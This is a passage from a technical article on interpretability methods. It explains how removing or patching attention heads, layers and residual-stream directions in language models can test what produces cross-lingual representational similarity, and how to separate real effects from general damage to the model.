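The first term rewards good predictions. The second pushes gates open if λ is positive and closed if it is negative, with $\sigma^{-1}$ capped so that the first term dominates. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ = 0, then continue from that result twice, once with a positive λ and once with a negative λ. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open when λ is negative, interfering if its gate stays closed when λ is positive, and irrelevant if its gate follows the sign of λ. Fitting takes minutes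 even for models with billions of parameters.

They repeated this with ten random seeds for each task. The table gives the share of heads in Llama-3.1-8B that were facilitating.

| Task | In all ten fits | In at least one fit |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% | 68.5% |
| Common sense | 18.7% | 60.3% |
| Mathematics | 25.3% | 75.0% |

Across all models and tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit. Nam and colleagues conclude that models contain several sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if either of two heads is enough, one fit may keep the first and another the second. However, with ten fits, a head also has ten chances to look important because of noise, so the figures for "at least one fit" probably overstate how many heads matter. Testing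 whether each fitted set is sufficient on new data would help distinguish redundancy from noise.

Gates show which heads matter but not what they compute. Closing a gate is a form of zero ablation and has the same drawbacks. To study convergence, researchers would have to replace the prediction term with one for similarity. This term should penalise any change in the matched-pair contrast from its value in the intact model, because if it rewarded high similarity, the gates could make all inputs look alike. A half-open gate scales down a head's output instead of removing it, so researchers should round the gates to 0 or 1 and measure again.

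### What "the component responsible" can mean

In a distributed network, the heads that are enough to preserve an effect may differ from those that researchers must remove to destroy it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyzes this difference in circuits with parallel, serial and additive parts. A chain needs every link to preserve the effect, so removing any one link destroys it. When components work in parallel, any one of them is enough, so researchers must remove them all to destroy the effect. Two studies can therefore correctly identify different heads if one tests what preserves the effect and the other tests what destroys it.

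When heads work in parallel, there may be no single head that produces the similarity. In that case, "the model needs at least one of heads 5, 9 and 12 to produce the similarity" is more accurate than "head 5 produces the similarity". It is also easier to test, by removing all three heads and then restoring each one alone.

The number of heads involved also does not show how many the task requires. When Singh and colleagues trained their model with only one active head in the second layer, it still learned the task, though more slowly, whichever head they chose. The extra heads may exist because they speed up learning, even though the finished model can do without most of them.

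### Whether a head is the right unit

A single head can do several jobs, and removing it stops all of them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found heads in Pythia-1B that probably both perform induction and attend to the first token. A drop in similarity after removing such a head would not show which of the two jobs mattered.

Nam and colleagues tested whether two related abilities depend on different attention heads. They trained gates on the heads to stop Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from inferring tasks from examples while keeping its ability to follow written instructions, then tested the gates on a task left out of training. When that task was forming plurals, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% with examples, as intended, but also from 98% to 21% with instructions. For three of the other five tasks, accuracy with instructions fell little. The two abilities therefore seem to share important heads for some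 tasks but not for others.

The opposite problem arises when many heads write to the same direction in the residual stream. If ten heads each supply a tenth of a shared signal, removing one head has little effect, but deleting the direction removes the whole signal. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* looked for such directions by adding up how strongly all heads and the embedding and unembedding matrices read from or write to each one. From the ten strongest, it chose the two that carried the most positional information relative to token information. Deleting these two directions (out of 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B) before every layer and before the final output removed 82–96% of the benefit of repetition in six models.

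This is weaker evidence for a specific shared channel than it appears, because the deletions also damaged the models in general. In Pythia-6.9B, the loss on ordinary text rose by 8.6 nats, which makes the correct next token about 5,000 times less likely on average. Deleting the two directions along which the model's activations vary most did similar damage and destroyed nearly as much of the benefit (84.5%, compared with 89.5%). Deleting random directions did almost no damage, so it is a poor control. The result is more convincing for GPT-2 small, where the loss rose by 1.6 nats. However, removing the community of 30 heads destroyed slightly more of the benefit and raised the loss by only 0.51 nats.

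For convergence, researchers could combine the two units by removing only what a head writes along the shared directions. If the columns of *V* are orthonormal vectors for those directions and μ is the head's average output, the head's contribution becomes

$$W_O^h r^h\;-\;VV^\top W_O^h\,(r^h-\mu)$$

Removing only the shared directions from a head's output leaves the rest of the output intact, so it interferes less with the head's other functions. Researchers could do this to one head at a time and then to all heads together. As a control, they could repeat both tests with directions that carry as much variation but are not shared. If similarity falls only when they change all the heads, and falls less in the control, the shared directions are a better unit of analysis than any single head.

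## Removing whole layers, and similarity that changes because the model is damaged

When many heads contribute to the same effect, researchers can remove a whole layer instead of identifying each one. But this removes much more of the model, which makes it harder to tell a specific loss of similarity from the effects of general damage.

### Attention, the feed-forward block or both

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write a layer as two additions to the residual stream *h*:

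$$\hat h_l=h_l+\mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)),\qquad h_{l+1}=\hat h_l+\mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat h_l))$$

Researchers can therefore remove three different things:

| Part removed | What the next layer receives |
|---|---|
| Attention | $h_l+\mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$ |
| Feed-forward block | $\hat h_l$ |
| Both | $h_l$ |

In the first case, the feed-forward block still runs, but its input lacks the attention output, so its output changes too. The effects of removing each part separately may therefore not add up to the effect of removing both.

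In all three cases, $h_l$ still reaches the next layer with everything the earlier layers added, so any similarity already present in $h_l$ is kept. If researchers skip the whole layer and measure similarity right after it, they get the same score as the intact model had one layer earlier, so they learn something new only by measuring at later layers.

Attention usually changes the stream less than the feed-forward block does. *GatePrune* (2025), which presents a method for shrinking models, describes attention layers as highly redundant for this reason. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that each layer's contribution, relative to the size of the stream, dropped around the middle of the network, most steeply for attention. However, only attention moves information between tokens. If the similarity of two sentences depends on each sentence's meaning being gathered into its last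 token, removing attention alone is a more specific test than skipping the whole layer.

### Early, middle and late layers

Early work on layer removal measured performance. According to Csordás and colleagues, Lad and colleagues (2024) found that models still perform well when a layer is skipped or neighbouring layers are swapped, except near the beginning and end. Gromov and colleagues removed half of a model's layers without much effect on its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, though its performance on mathematics fell. *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers* (2025) uses the first finding to justify a design that skips middle layers for easier tokens.

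Csordás and colleagues instead measured how skipping a layer changes what later layers write. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on ten school maths problems, skipped one of its 80 layers at a time, and computed for every later layer *l*

$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1}-h_l\|}$$

where the bars mark the run with the skipped layer. The result is 0 if layer *l* writes exactly what it wrote before, and 1 if the change is as large as its original output. They took the maximum over all tokens and problems.

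Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the output of later layers much more than skipping one in the second half, even though the second-half layers were just as important for the model's predictions. When they skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effect at later ones, second-half layers had almost no effect, apart from a few near the top. They conclude that late layers mostly refine the prediction for the current token and do not compute results that other layers reuse.

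Ten problems is a small sample, but the low values are more convincing because they are maxima, so a single strongly affected token would have raised them. The result suggests that removing a late layer mainly removes that layer's own output, whereas removing an early layer also changes the output of many other layers. In tests of convergence, direct and total effects should therefore differ more for early layers.

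A related test on Llama 3.1 8B replaced one token's vector at a given layer with an average vector. On a simple arithmetic problem, replacements in about the first half of the network changed the answer's probabilities, but later ones had almost no effect. The information needed for the answer had apparently reached later tokens by then. If the same holds for sentences, the layers that move a sentence's meaning to its last token should be in the first half, so a search for them could start there.

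Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. Researchers who remove a layer before comparing two models should therefore keep the original layer numbers, because renumbering would pair layers at slightly different depths.

### Layers that barely change the stream

Many methods for shrinking models remove the layers whose output most resembles their input. They score each layer by one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over tokens. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compared this score with the accuracy lost when each layer is removed. Layer 16 of OLMo, an open language model, had a very low score, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average across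 ten datasets.

The correlation between the cosine score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so layers that changed the stream more tended to matter more, but only weakly. Hinostroza and colleagues also report that the score gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure is weaker evidence against the score than the correlations are, because they ranked 28 layers, and a random order would be wrong 96.4% of the time while even a good one would often be off by a place or two.

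They explain the mismatch by a snowball effect, in which a layer makes a small change that later layers amplify. They also prove that the mismatch can be extreme. For any set of distinct inputs, there is a transformer that has perfect accuracy but gets every answer wrong when the layer that changes its input least is removed.

How much a layer matters also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on one mathematics dataset and by about 1% on a coding dataset. A layer that looks unimportant on one set of inputs may therefore be essential for similarity on another.

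A nearly unchanged stream can be misleading about convergence even without a snowball effect. Suppose the last token has the vector (10, 0.5, 0) before a layer in every English sentence and (10, −0.5, 0) in every French one. The layer's attention then brings in the meaning by adding 1 to the third number for sentences about cats and subtracting 1 for sentences about dogs. Its input and output have a cosine similarity of 0.995, so by the usual score the layer does almost nothing.

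If we subtract the average vector, (10, 0, 0), an English sentence about a cat has a cosine of −1 with every French sentence before the layer, whatever the French sentence means. After the layer, its cosine is 0.6 with a French sentence about a cat but still −1 with one about a dog, so the layer has created the entire difference between matching and non-matching pairs.

A layer can also change the residual stream a lot without changing centred similarity, as when it adds the same large vector to every input. How much a layer changes its input is therefore a poor guide to which layers to test.

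### Why attention makes tokens alike

Removing a layer can also change how similar the tokens within one text are to each other, because attention averages them.

For example, suppose two tokens start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has an attention weight of 0.75 on itself and 0.25 on the other. With attention alone, they become (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.6. Each layer halves the difference between them.

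The weights in this example are fixed, but in a real attention layer they depend on the tokens. As tokens become more alike, their weights do too, and every position receives nearly the same average. This feedback helps explain the doubly exponential collapse that Dong and colleagues found in pure attention, which is much faster than repeated halving. Rank collapse refers to the end state, in which all tokens are identical and the table of their vectors has rank one.

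A skip connection adds the average to the original token instead of replacing it. The tokens become (1.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 1.75), with a cosine of only 0.28. The difference between them grows by half, but their common part doubles, so they still point in increasingly similar directions. The last row of the table adds a third token, which has a zero value vector and receives 80% of the attention, leaving weights of 0.15 and 0.05 for the other two.

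| Cosine after | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| With skip connection | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| With skip connection and a zero-value token | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.70 |

Real models can keep token representations distinct in other ways. The value and output matrices can reverse a direction, so that a head subtracts the average instead of adding it. Feed-forward blocks process each token separately and can turn a small difference into a large one. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (2024) shows that normalisation can also keep a broad class of inputs from collapsing onto a single line.

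Tokens can also converge without all becoming alike. In *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) study attention with a skip connection and normalisation but no feed-forward block. They prove that, under certain conditions on the value matrix, the tokens end up in two clusters pointing in opposite directions.

### Token convergence in trained models

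Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning from a control vantage point*, describe an experiment that made GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo much deeper by feeding the last layer's output back into the first. The prompts were 100 random sequences of 200 tokens. With enough passes, all tokens in a sequence aligned with the first one. This happened with and without feed-forward blocks, which sped up convergence in GPT-2 XL and slowed it in GPT-Neo. It also happened with random weights, so the tendency seems to come from the architecture.

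They also passed an ordinary sentence through GPT-2 XL repeatedly, feeding the final vectors back in as input, and converted the results into words. After one pass the words still varied, but after four nearly every position gave "The". This shows the effect of applying the layers repeatedly, but not what happens in normal use, because a model never receives its own final vectors as input during training.

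In ordinary use, tokens become more alike but rarely identical. *Part 1*, the first post in a LessWrong series on token clustering, measured the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. In GPT-2 small, that share reached 87–97% on long texts. ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly. Tokens in its small version collapsed almost completely, while the share in a larger version stayed below about 30% even after 48 repetitions. An untrained copy of the small version did not form clusters, unlike the random-weight models in the looping experiment. The two experiments used different models and numbers of layers, so their disagreement doesn't show whether training causes clustering in general.

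Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained a GPT-2 Medium model and found that cosine similarities peaked strongly at 1 in layers 12 and 24. They then changed attention so that its scores carried over from layer to layer. This kept the similarities low and improved perplexity from 20.85 to 19.61, but the change could have improved predictions for reasons other than the lower similarity.

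Both GPT-2 results use cosine similarity without subtracting the mean vector first, so a few very large coordinates could account for much of the similarity. Repeating the measurements with centred vectors would show how much the tokens really converge.

### The first token as a brake

Many attention heads give most of their attention to the first token, even when it is only a start marker. In Llama 3.1 405B, this marker receives almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this prevents too much mixing between tokens. In one head examined closely in the paper, the marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it added almost nothing to the stream, as in the last row of the table above.

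To test this, they removed the marker from prompts to Gemma 7B. Attention then spread over more tokens, and replacing a single word ("greatest" with "best") affected the vectors of the other tokens much more. At the final layer, the token vectors were closer to their average than they were with the marker, and this difference grew with prompt length. Distance from the average also depends on the vectors' lengths, so centred cosines would better measure whether the tokens became more alike.

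They also trained small models with the marker always in first position. Removing the marker from the input nearly eliminated first-token attention and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Models trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first, and performed just as well when the marker was missing. Together, the two experiments are the closest evidence in these studies that damage can make representations more alike. But the increase in similarity was found in Gemma and the increase in loss in the small models, so nobody has shown both changes in one model.

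A second experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) removed the output of the first feed-forward block in LLaMA3 8B at the first token only. This stopped that token from developing its usual massive activations, and the share of heads that attend strongly to it fell from at least 85% to zero. According to Barbero and colleagues' argument, the other tokens should then have mixed more. But the entropy of the token vectors, which is low when they lie along few directions, stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02.

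The two results can both be right, because entropy depends heavily on the length of a single vector. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that the strongest direction accounts for at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the total squared length. If the first vector has length 100 and each of 99 others has length 1, this is 99%, even if the 99 are at right angles to each other. Removing the long vector therefore raises entropy even if the remaining tokens become more alike. Computing the entropy without the first token would show what happens to the rest.

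Skipping a block for some tokens can also prevent them from becoming similar without harming the model. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, studied LLaVA-1.5 7B, which reads images and text. In the second feed-forward block, some image tokens come to point in almost the same direction as the first token. Skipping the block for these tokens prevented this, while the average score on a range of tests went from 52.7 to 52.8. The tokens seem to carry little information, since deleting them made no difference either. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that massive activations keep a stable direction once they have formed, so without such an intervention this kind of similarity can last through many layers.

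### When a broken model looks more convergent

Collapse within a text can also make different texts look alike. In one case that Rodríguez Abella and colleagues discuss, all tokens converge to a direction that, apart from its sign, depends only on the model's weights. Two unrelated texts could then end up with the same vector, and a sentence and its translation would look perfectly aligned for the same reason.

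A small calculation shows how to recognise this. Take 100 English sentences and their French translations, and let each vector be the sum of three parts at right angles to each other. One part is common to all sentences, one belongs to the meaning, and one is specific to the individual sentence. With squared lengths *c*², *m*² and *s*², the cosines are

$$\text{matched}=\frac{c^2+m^2}{c^2+m^2+s^2},\qquad \text{unmatched}=\frac{c^2}{c^2+m^2+s^2}$$

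The table compares the intact model with two removals. The first takes away most of the sentence-specific part. The second breaks the model, so that it produces nearly the same vector for every input and keeps only a quarter of *m*². Effective dimension is the participation ratio, computed without subtracting the mean.

| | Intact | Less specific | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*², *m*², *s*² | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 0.2 | 48.5, 0.5, 1 |
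| Matched cosine | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Unmatched cosine | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| Matched-pair contrast | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| Effective dimension | 14.3 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Vector length | 2.0 | 1.8 | 7.1 |

Subtracting the mean removes the common part of the representations and shows that the first removal increased convergence while the second, which broke the model, reduced it. The matched cosine rises from about 0.67 to 0.91 in the first case and falls to 0.33 in the second. Without this correction, looking only at translations would suggest that both removals increased convergence, and that the second increased it more.

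The similarity of unmatched pairs is the first thing to check, because if it rises as much as that of matched pairs, this suggests a general effect. But the average cosine can be close to zero even when all the vectors have collapsed onto one line. This happens if they form two equally large, opposite clusters, like the tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' theory. Plotting all the cosines would reveal the collapse.

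Effective dimension also detects opposite clusters, because it falls to one when they form. Researchers should compute it both with and without subtracting the mean. In the broken model, it falls from 14.3 to 1.1 without the subtraction but rises from about 137 to 179 with it, because most of what remains is specific to individual sentences. A moderate fall is not necessarily a bad sign, as the second column shows.

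The effective dimension can be low just because a few vectors are much longer than the rest. Recomputing it with all vectors scaled to the same length tests for this. A change in length alone is weaker evidence of damage, because later layers normalise their input.

The last check is the loss on ordinary text unrelated to the sentences in the similarity test. If it rises sharply, any change in similarity could come from general damage, so researchers need damage-matched controls. These are hard to find for whole layers, because a 32-layer model has only 31 others to compare with, and few of those are at a similar depth and would cause similar damage if removed. Removing random sets of heads and feed-forward blocks from nearby layers would give many more comparisons.

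## How to judge a result and which further test to run

When researchers remove heads or layers, representational similarity can fall or stay the same, and so can the model's performance. Each of the four combinations supports a different claim and has its own alternative explanations.

### Four possible outcomes

| Similarity | Performance | Claim it supports | Rival explanations | Test that separates them |
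|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | The model relies on these components for both | General damage; the components only feed others that do the work | Damage-matched controls; cutting single connections |
| Falls | Holds | The similarity depends on these components, but the task can do without them | The task is too easy to show a loss; only a constant shared by all inputs disappeared | Log-probabilities on a harder task; subtracting the mean |
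| Holds | Falls | The components help with the task in some way other than by producing the similarity | Self-repair; redundancy; a measure that misses the loss | Freezing later components; joint removal; deleting a direction that should lower the score |
| Holds | Holds | The model can do without these components on these inputs | The same three; a mistake in the code; too small a set | Checking the cut; removing larger sets |

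Similarity "holds" only if the confidence interval for the share that remains is entirely above the cut-off for a negligible loss.

When both fall, general damage is the main concern. It is unlikely to explain the broken word grid in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, because removing induction heads did not break the grid.

When removing a component lowers accuracy or similarity but not both, the result is harder to attribute to general damage. Pinier and colleagues found that removing the repetition heads lowered accuracy, while similarity across formats rose slightly. In the experiment on image tokens, skipping a feed-forward block kept the tokens from becoming alike without lowering test scores.

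### An invented test from start to finish

Suppose researchers suspect that 20 heads in a 32-layer model align English and French sentences. All the numbers in this example are invented.

1. They write 400 sentences in both languages. They use 200 to rank the heads and choose the read-out point, and keep the other 200 for the test.
2. They pair each English sentence with its translation, and also with a French sentence of similar length and topic but different meaning.
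3. They measure cosine similarity in the residual stream after layer 20, at the last token. Before and after the removal, they subtract each language's average vector.
4. They replace the output of all 20 heads with its average over sentences in both languages.
5. They repeat the removal with 200 random sets of heads from the same layers, chosen to raise the loss on ordinary text by about as much.

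| | Matched pairs | Unmatched pairs | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Without the 20 heads | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Without a damage-matched set (average) | | | 0.27 |

Similarity falls by 0.17 for matched pairs but only 0.01 for unmatched pairs, so the removal did not simply make all sentences less alike. The contrast between the two therefore falls by 0.16. Equally harmful removals lower it by 0.04, so damage to the model leaves 0.12 of the drop unexplained, or about 39% of the original contrast.

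This subtraction assumes that damage reduces the contrast by a fixed amount. If damage instead shrinks it proportionally, we should compare 0.15 with 0.27, and the loss beyond damage is 44%. Researchers should therefore report all three contrasts, not just the 39%.

Suppose also that none of the 200 control sets lowers the contrast to 0.15, which gives a p-value of 1/201, or about 0.005. The remaining share of the contrast is 48%, with a range of 40% to 57% from resampling whole meanings. This is a partial loss by the cut-offs suggested earlier.

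The result supports the claim that these 20 heads contribute to the similarity between English sentences and their French translations, in this model, at this layer and on sentences like these. It does not show that the heads produce 39% of the alignment, because other components may have compensated for the loss or may already have been performing the same function. Freezing later components would test for compensation, and removing heads jointly would test for redundancy. The result also does not show whether all 20 heads matter or what produces the remaining 0.15.

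The heads may also serve a more general purpose than aligning languages. Brinton and colleagues found that removing heads important for translation also made models worse at a multiple-choice knowledge test. A quick check is to repeat the measurement with English sentences and their English paraphrases. If that contrast also falls by half, the heads probably help represent meaning in general. If it barely changes, the claim about aligning languages becomes much stronger.

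### Restoring only the suspected heads

To test whether the suspected heads are sufficient, researchers can disable every head up to the read-out point by replacing its output with its average, then restore only the suspected ones. The share of the similarity that returns is

$$\frac{S_{\text{restored}}-S_{\text{disabled}}}{S_{\text{intact}}-S_{\text{disabled}}}$$

Kowalyshyn and colleagues use a formula of this kind for patching. In the invented example, suppose the contrast is 0.02 with all the heads disabled and 0.17 with the 20 suspected heads restored. Restoring those heads then recovers 0.15 of the missing 0.29, or 52%. If restoring 20 random heads from the same layers recovers almost nothing, this is good evidence that the suspected heads can produce about half of the contrast without the other heads, though still with help from the feed-forward blocks.

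The result depends on how researchers restore the heads. If the heads run on the disabled model's residual stream, any head that needs information from an earlier one will look useless. If researchers instead insert outputs recorded in the intact model, those outputs already reflect what all earlier layers computed.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* uses an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to illustrate the second problem. A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's recorded output brings back "Prize", although the neuron could not have produced that output without the head. So if restoring a late head's output brings back a behaviour, that is weak evidence that the head produces the behaviour without help from earlier components.

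Restoring a removed head at only some token positions shows where the model depends on it. After removing the clock-time head from Qwen2.5-7B, Quirke found that restoring its output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. But this does not show what the head contributes at those positions. Quirke found eight heads or sets of heads that repaired at least 70% of the damage in this way, but the supposed computation did not transfer to another prompt for any of them.

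Lasnier and colleagues added heads' average outputs to a model to make it translate without instructions. Neither the language heads nor the translation heads were enough alone. Multiplying the outputs by 0.5 to 3 worked best, and much larger values could break the model. This method is less useful for testing similarity, because centring cancels the same vector added to every sentence.

### Patching outputs between inputs

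Patching can show what information attention heads carry. Researchers could run the model on an English sentence about a dog, but replace the suspected heads' outputs with those from an English sentence about a cat. If these heads carry the meaning that aligns the languages, the dog sentence's representation should move towards that of the cat sentence in French.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-70B sequences of random words that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. In one pair of prompts, the same word had a different role in the pattern, so patching a head that carries the role should change the answer. In another pair, the pattern stayed the same but two words swapped places, which identified heads that carry the word itself.

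Yang and colleagues then removed larger and larger sets of the heads they had found, testing on 20 prompts they had not used to select the heads. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers did this only when almost all of the model's heads were gone. They conclude that the heads they found are sufficient and necessary.

This is strong evidence that the heads matter, but "sufficient" is a weaker claim here than in a restoration test, because the rest of the model was still working normally. Using the lowest-scoring heads as controls also makes the difference look larger than it would with random heads from the same layers. The team measured similarity between the heads' outputs, and the pattern mostly matched the words' roles for two of the three types of head. But they measured it only in the intact model, so the removals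 do not show what the similarity depends on.

Patching can also transfer much more than the intended information, as it did with the clock-time head. In the English–French test, researchers can check for this by inserting outputs from a paraphrase of the dog sentence, which should barely change the representation. If the paraphrase changes it as much as the cat sentence does, the heads are probably not carrying meaning specifically.

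The choice of score can also mislead. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that a score based on the difference between two answers can improve because the model has become worse at one of them. Similarly, a score that subtracts similarity to the French dog sentence from similarity to the French cat sentence would rise if the patch merely damaged the dog sentence's representation, so researchers should report both similarities.

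If patching has no effect, the method may not be sensitive enough. Quirke checked this by adding a vector known to carry a task. The vector raised the success rate from 27% to 80% on prompts that did not specify the task, but had no effect on prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite. So if patching a head fails to override an explicit instruction, that is weak evidence that the head does not carry the task.

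### Removing a direction instead of a head

Deleting a direction can be more specific than removing a head with several jobs, and it can reveal a signal shared by many heads.

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, studied translation in three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added up the average outputs of the heads that mattered most for translating English words into one other language, then removed the direction of this sum from the residual stream. Correct translations fell in the models' rankings of possible next tokens, both for that language and for others. Accuracy on 11 other tests changed by at most one or two points, so general damage to the models is an unlikely explanation.

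The experiment is less informative about how badly translation suffered because, as Laiyk and colleagues point out, a word can move thousands of places in the ranking without being near the top. They also did not measure whether words and their translations became less similar. A study of convergence could use their method but should measure the matched-pair contrast after the deletion.

Changing activations along a direction can also produce an effect through a route the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens when the chosen direction mixes two unrelated ones. Suppose the first number in a vector distinguishes two inputs, but no later layer uses it. Later layers do use the second number, but it is always zero. The two inputs then have the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and researchers choose the diagonal direction (1, 1).

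Patching a direction can change a model's output even if later layers never used the difference between the inputs. For example, if two inputs are represented as (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and later layers read only the second number, patching the direction (1, 1) from the first input into the second gives (0, 1). Later layers now receive a 1 where they had always received 0, so the output may change. Deleting the direction has a similar effect, because the inputs become (½, −½) and (−½, ½). Patching the whole vector avoids the problem because it inserts (1, 0), which keeps the second number at 0. Before interpreting a change in output, it is therefore worth checking whether the part of the direction that later layers read already differs between inputs in the intact model.

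The directions that carry a signal can also vary between inputs. Ransome found that the word grid sometimes lay in different directions even when the words and their positions stayed the same, so deleting a direction found on one set of texts may miss the signal in another. Before concluding that the signal does not matter, researchers should check that the direction still separates the relevant inputs in the test data.

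### Cutting one connection

To test whether a head A works through a particular later head B, researchers can change only what B receives from A, a method known as path patching:

1. They run the intact model and record the residual stream $x_B$ that B reads.
2. They subtract A's contribution and add its replacement, which gives $x_B-W_O^{A}(r_A-\tilde r_A)$.
3. They compute B's output from this altered stream.
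4. They insert that output into the intact run, let later components respond and measure similarity again.

This distinguishes two cases that can look the same under ordinary removal. A may affect similarity only through B, or A may affect it directly while B strengthens or weakens the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes that A connects directly to the outcome only in the second case.

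In the invented example, if cutting the connections from the 20 heads to a group of heads in layer 18 lowers the contrast by 0.10, out of the total drop of 0.16, that is good evidence that much of the effect goes through that group. If the drop is close to zero, the 20 heads may still work through the group indirectly, because the method doesn't cut routes that pass through another component first. The same information may also reach the read-out point by a parallel route.

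The number of connections also makes results harder to judge. Twenty heads and 100 later ones form up to 2,000 pairs, so the largest effect could easily be noise, which researchers can check by testing it on new data. It makes sense to start with groups of heads and cut single connections only within the groups that matter.

### What a report has to state

Even a careful experiment can lead to an overstated conclusion. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) examined 186 claims from 50 papers on the inner workings of models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. That share is uncertain, because it ranged from 34% to 66% when seven language models rated the same claims.

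Joshi and colleagues consider even "necessary" too strong for an ordinary ablation, because an average effect does not show what would have happened on each input. Similarity results have the same problem, since the contrast can halve whether every pair loses half of it or half of the pairs lose all of it. Researchers can still reasonably use "necessary" if they specify the model and inputs and show how the effect varies between pairs.

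Researchers following the checklist state what they measured, what kind of evidence it provides, which alternative explanations remain and where the claim stops applying. The table below lists the details that matter most for removal experiments on similarity, and its last column continues the invented example.

| Item | What to state | English–French test |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What is compared with what, and the expected change | Removing the 20 heads lowers the contrast between translations and unrelated sentences |
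| Read-out point | Layer, component, token position and preprocessing | Residual stream after layer 20, last token, each language's average subtracted |
| Replacement value | The value, the inputs behind it and the positions changed | Average over English and French sentences, at every position except the first |
| Selection data | How and on which inputs researchers chose the heads and their number | Drop in contrast on 200 meanings that are not in the test |
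| Controls | Number of sets, what they match and how closely | 200 sets from the same layers, with the damage from each |
| Effect sizes | Scores before and after, with intervals | Contrast of 0.31 before and 0.15 after, with 0.27 for controls; 40–57% remains |
| Contrary results | Measures, layers, models or methods that disagree | No clear drop at layer 28; a smaller drop with resampling |

A report should include contrary results because they can change the conclusion. For example, if the contrast recovers by layer 28, the heads may matter only for an intermediate stage. The report should also include failed and missing tests. Quirke states that the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. One additional test on a Llama model failed before the intervention could begin, and Quirke counted it as evidence for neither side.
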